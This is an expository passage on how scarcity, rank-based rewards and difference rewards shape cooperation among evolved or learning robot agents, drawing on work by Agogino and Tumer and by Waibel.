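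Rosseau and colleagues expect scarcity to have a similar effect in a survival game where agents can reproduce. While food is plentiful, agents should help any others that share some of their genes. As the population approaches the number that the environment can support, helping a distant relative uses up resources that a closer one could have had. In their example, one agent shares 60% of its genes with each of two others, which share only 20% with each other. If scarcity makes cooperation worthwhile only above 50%, the first agent has two allies that are each other's enemies. They have not yet tested this.

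Conclusions about such competition apply to reward by rank and other rewards that subtract teammates' results, because these are scarce by design. They also apply to any method that replaces the worst policies with copies of the best. Reward is also limited if it is real money paid out of what the team produces, which is the condition behind Holmström's theorem. The conclusions do not apply to ordinary individual or team reward, where an agent loses nothing when another's reward rises.

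### Counterfactuals as fitness

Natural selection depends on the offspring that organisms actually leave, so costly help spreads only if some benefit returns to the helper or to others that carry the same genes. In artificial evolution, a designer can calculate what a teammate would have achieved without help and give the helper credit for the difference. Agogino and Tumer's algorithm did this for rovers that were not clones, evolved in separate populations and shared no payoffs.

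Agents with difference rewards therefore do not need to be related to help one another. Clearing raises a robot's own reward, so it is no longer altruistic in terms of that reward. In Waibel's third task, a simple record of which robots moved each large token was enough to sustain cooperation in mixed teams, and cooperation collapsed when the researchers stopped using that record.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning shares evolution's difficulty with changes that help only when several individuals make them together. Even with difference rewards, none of four hauling robots gains by switching to the heavy token alone. A cloned team can get past this through a single mutation that sends all four robots to the token and raises output from 8 to 10. The best output, 14, would require two clones to carry while the other two hauled, so the shared program would need some way to tell the clones apart.
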